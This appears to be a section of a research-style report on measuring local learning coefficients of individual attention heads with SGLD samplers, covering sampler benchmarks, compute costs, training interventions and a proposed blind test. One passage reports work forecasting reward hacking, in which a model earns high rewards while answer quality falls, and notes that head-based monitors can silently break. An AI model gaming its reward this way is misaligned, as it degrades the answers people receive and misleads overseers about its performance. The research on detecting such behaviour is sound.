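The usual proofs that SGLD samples correctly do not cover losses that grow this fast. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that the proofs' assumptions fail even for deep linear networks with as few as two layers. These networks only multiply their input by one matrix after another. In practice, a sampler that starts at the checkpoint often gives good estimates anyway. Hitchcock and Hoogland say that explaining why is an open problem.

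### Testing samplers against known values

For most networks, nobody can check an LLC estimate against the exact value, because calculating that value requires an algebraic procedure that is intractable for networks of their size. Deep linear networks are an exception, so Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on randomly generated ones with about 100,000 to 100 million weights.

One of the samplers, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step size by the square root of the average. Weights with steep gradients therefore have smaller step sizes.

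Every sampler gave correct values on average at some step size. But at the step sizes where ordinary SGLD was accurate, many of its runs broke down. The RMSProp version and a related sampler, AdamSGLD, worked over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. In the larger networks, they also ranked pairs of networks correctly over a wider range. Correct ranking is especially important for finding boundaries, because boundaries depend on whether the LLC rises or falls.

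The errors also depended on how degenerate the minimum was. In networks with up to about 10,000 weights, ordinary SGLD was accurate at less degenerate minima and too low at the most degenerate ones. The RMSProp version was consistently too high at the less degenerate minima and only slightly too high at the others. Both samplers therefore exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of minimum. If transformers behave similarly, a head that becomes more degenerate will appear to change more than it does.

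Deep linear networks do not cover every kind of degeneracy. Their LLC is always half the difference between the dimension of the full weight space and the dimension of the set of equally good weights. For a single weight with a loss of w⁴, this rule would give 1/2, but the LLC is 1/4. A sampler could pass the whole benchmark and still misestimate the LLC for such weights.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried two of the samplers, ordinary SGLD and the RMSProp version, on a real attention head. The head was in a four-layer transformer with 32 heads and no feed-forward blocks that they had trained on the Pile. They tracked the head's LLC through training at four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. The RMSProp curves were more consistent across step sizes, and the loss had fewer spikes during sampling. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version returned an error value, while ordinary SGLD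 could return plausible but inaccurate estimates without any obvious warning.

The true LLC of this head is unknown, but the curves for different step sizes disagree, so at least one estimate must be wrong at each checkpoint where they differ. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, because they could have the same bias.

One head is too few to estimate how often SGLD fails in this way. Wang and colleagues used ordinary SGLD for the two-layer model, but the benchmark does not show that their curves are wrong. The heads' final LLCs also agree with the ablation counts of memorized sequences. The timing of a boundary is less certain, because a change in nβ may have moved one end of LM3 by 1,000 steps. There is also little reason to trust a boundary that appears at only one SGLD step size.

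### The cost of a curve for every head

Each of Hitchcock and Hoogland's curves took about 15 minutes on a TPUv4, a Google machine-learning chip. Training the whole four-layer model took about an hour. At 15 minutes per head, measuring sixteen heads would take four hours, and reliability checks would multiply that time.

| Measurement | Curves | Time on one TPUv4 |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 1 | 15 minutes |
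| Sixteen heads | 16 | 4 hours |
| Sixteen heads, four step sizes | 64 | 16 hours |
| The same for four training runs | 256 | 64 hours |

A two-layer model would probably take somewhat less time per curve. Using several chips in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

Measuring one head takes almost as much compute as measuring the whole model. The sampler changes only that head's weights, but it has to run text through the entire model to calculate the loss, then work back from the loss to the head. In a larger model, each curve therefore takes more compute, and there are usually more heads to measure.

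Pythia-1B has roughly 250 times as many weights as the four-layer model and four times as many heads. If the time per curve grew in proportion to the number of weights, one head would take about 60 hours and all 128 heads about 8,000 hours, or eleven months on one chip. Larger models use such chips more efficiently, which could reduce the time, but they may also need more sampling steps.

Measurement may take less compute relative to training as models grow. *Patterning* makes this argument for susceptibilities, which come from the same kind of sampling. When developers train models in the most compute-efficient way, training compute grows with the square of model size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed number of parts at one checkpoint grows in proportion to model size. This advantage does not apply to a family such as Pythia, whose models all train for the same number of steps.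 The starting ratio is also high, since mapping the susceptibilities of the two-layer model at a single checkpoint took about three times as much compute as training it.

Barez and colleagues note that refined LLCs take a lot of computation to estimate and that researchers have demonstrated them only on toy models. The estimates for Pythia-1B used curvature instead of sampling. Measuring whole layers first, and then only the heads in layers that change, would save computation while still using sampling, but it would miss heads whose changes offset each other within a layer.

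### What a missed change would matter for

Failing to detect a change during training can leave a safety risk unnoticed. Barez and colleagues point out that if a capability can appear after a little more training, tests at earlier checkpoints give only limited assurance about the final model. They also warn against treating a smooth loss curve as evidence that no such change occurred.

A missed change can also leave an explanation out of date. Suppose developers monitor a model by reading the output of one head, and the head's role later changes. The monitor may stop working even though the model still performs the same task. If the whole-model curve shows no boundary, the developers would have no reason to recheck the monitor.

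Changes inside a model sometimes precede changes in what it can do. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a model that fills in missing words developed attention to syntactic relations before its scores on a grammar test improved. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge had plateaued. In both cases, measuring the right heads in time could have given advance warning.

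However, nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, choose a measure that fits it and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues make the same criticism of LLC evidence, where researchers have largely matched transitions to known events after training, and conclude that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition. Hindsight also makes false boundaries harder to recognize, because with sixteen curves, one is likely to have a boundary near any known event.

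Some forecasts do not require measuring individual heads. Barez and colleagues report work by Abahana and colleagues on reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards while the quality of its answers falls. Their predictor used training diagnostics such as how far the model had drifted and how varied its outputs were. It ranked a random case of later reward hacking above a random case without it 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

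How serious a miss is relative to a false alarm depends on what happens after an alarm. Biderman and colleagues, who used smaller or partly trained models to predict which training texts a large model would memorize, gave priority to avoiding misses. A miss could mean training a full model that leaks private text, while a false alarm meant only abandoning a cheap trial run. By the same reasoning, a sensitive search of every head makes sense if each alarm leads to a quick ablation test. If each alarm stopped an expensive training run, seven false boundaries per run would be unacceptable.

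### Changing a circuit on purpose

Counting missed changes requires knowing which changes happened, and observation alone rarely provides a complete list. Experimenters can solve part of this problem by causing a particular change themselves, as *Patterning* did with the induction circuit of the two-layer model.

The study used susceptibilities to score how strongly each token in the training text was associated with the induction circuit. It then retrained the model from scratch, multiplying the loss on the most strongly associated tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. A weight of 0 removes these tokens' influence on training, and a weight of 1 leaves training unchanged. It trained four models with each weight for about 20,000 steps, well past the point where the induction circuit normally forms.

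Almost no induction heads formed with a weight of 0. The heads formed earlier with weights of 2 and 4, and attended more strongly to the tokens they should copy from. Models with a weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. The heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns also rose earlier with the higher weights, and stayed about ten times smaller with a weight of 0.

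The intervention also affected the whole-model loss. On ordinary text, the loss curves for weights of 0, 1 and 2 began to separate at about the time the induction circuit normally forms. The curve for a weight of 4 separated earlier. This comparison used one model for each weight.

Comparing runs is easier than finding a boundary in a single run. The difference between two loss curves can reveal an effect even when neither curve has a visible bend, but someone monitoring an ordinary training run has no altered copy to compare it with. With a weight of 0, the intervention also changed more than induction, including the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

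Another experiment in *Patterning* comes closer to showing a known change that the loss misses. The study replaced about half of the closing curly brackets in the training text with runs of 1 to 50 brackets. The retrained model's susceptibility map contained a new group of tokens, arranged by how many brackets came before them, but its loss on the original text was nearly identical to the original model's. However, the study found the new group by measuring susceptibilities on the altered text and did not link it to a particular head.

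*Patterning* also predicted changes in the LLC before measuring them. The models in this part of the study classified strings of parentheses, and their training data fit both a nesting rule, which requires correctly nested parentheses, and a counting rule, which requires only equal numbers of opening and closing ones. The study predicted that adding almost-nested strings would raise the LLC of models that used the nesting rule, and it did. It also predicted that adding strings with almost equal numbers would raise the LLC of models that used the counting rule, but the LLC fell for both kinds of model, and fell more for those that used the nesting rule.

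Retraining still shifted the models towards the intended rule in both cases. The predictions about the LLC therefore partly held, but they were about fully trained models, not the timing of a boundary. The study reports neither LLC curves nor curvature for the language models with altered induction circuits, and it does not compare methods for finding the change.

### A blind comparison

A fair test would combine such interventions with a comparison in which nobody analyzing the curves knows which runs changed.

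1. Split a training run at a randomly chosen checkpoint. Continue one copy on the original data and another with extra weight on induction tokens. In a third copy, give the same extra weight to randomly chosen tokens, to show the effect of reweighting itself.
2. Use several strengths of intervention, including some too weak to make a visible difference to the loss.
3. Date the change in the heads by their attention patterns and by ablation, which neither detection method uses.
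4. Use separate runs to choose the sampler settings, smoothing and thresholds, so that both methods have a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each unaltered run. Give both methods the same total computation.
5. Remove the labels from the curves. For each run, record whether each method finds a change, at which step and, for the single-head curves, in which head.

All measurements should use the original text, because switching to different text could itself cause a jump in the curves. Altering the data does not guarantee a change in the heads, so the test also needs one that attention patterns or ablation can confirm.

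Scoring must account for how many boundaries each method reports. Suppose a boundary is correct if it falls within a quarter of a doubling of the step count on either side of the known change. In a run of 20,000 steps, a boundary placed at random on a logarithmic scale after step 900 has about an 11 percent chance of being correct. Three random boundaries in the whole-model curve would include at least one correct boundary 30 percent of the time. Three in each of sixteen head curves, or 48 in total, would do so 99.7 percent of the time.

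Four runs per condition, as in *Patterning*, would be too few to check the false-alarm rate. A method that raised a false alarm in 20 percent of unaltered runs would still have a 41 percent chance of raising none in four runs. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 5 percent would take at least 59 unaltered runs, with no false alarms in any of them. At 15 minutes per curve, measuring sixteen heads in 59 runs would take 236 hours on one TPUv4, about four times as long as training the models if each took an hour to train.
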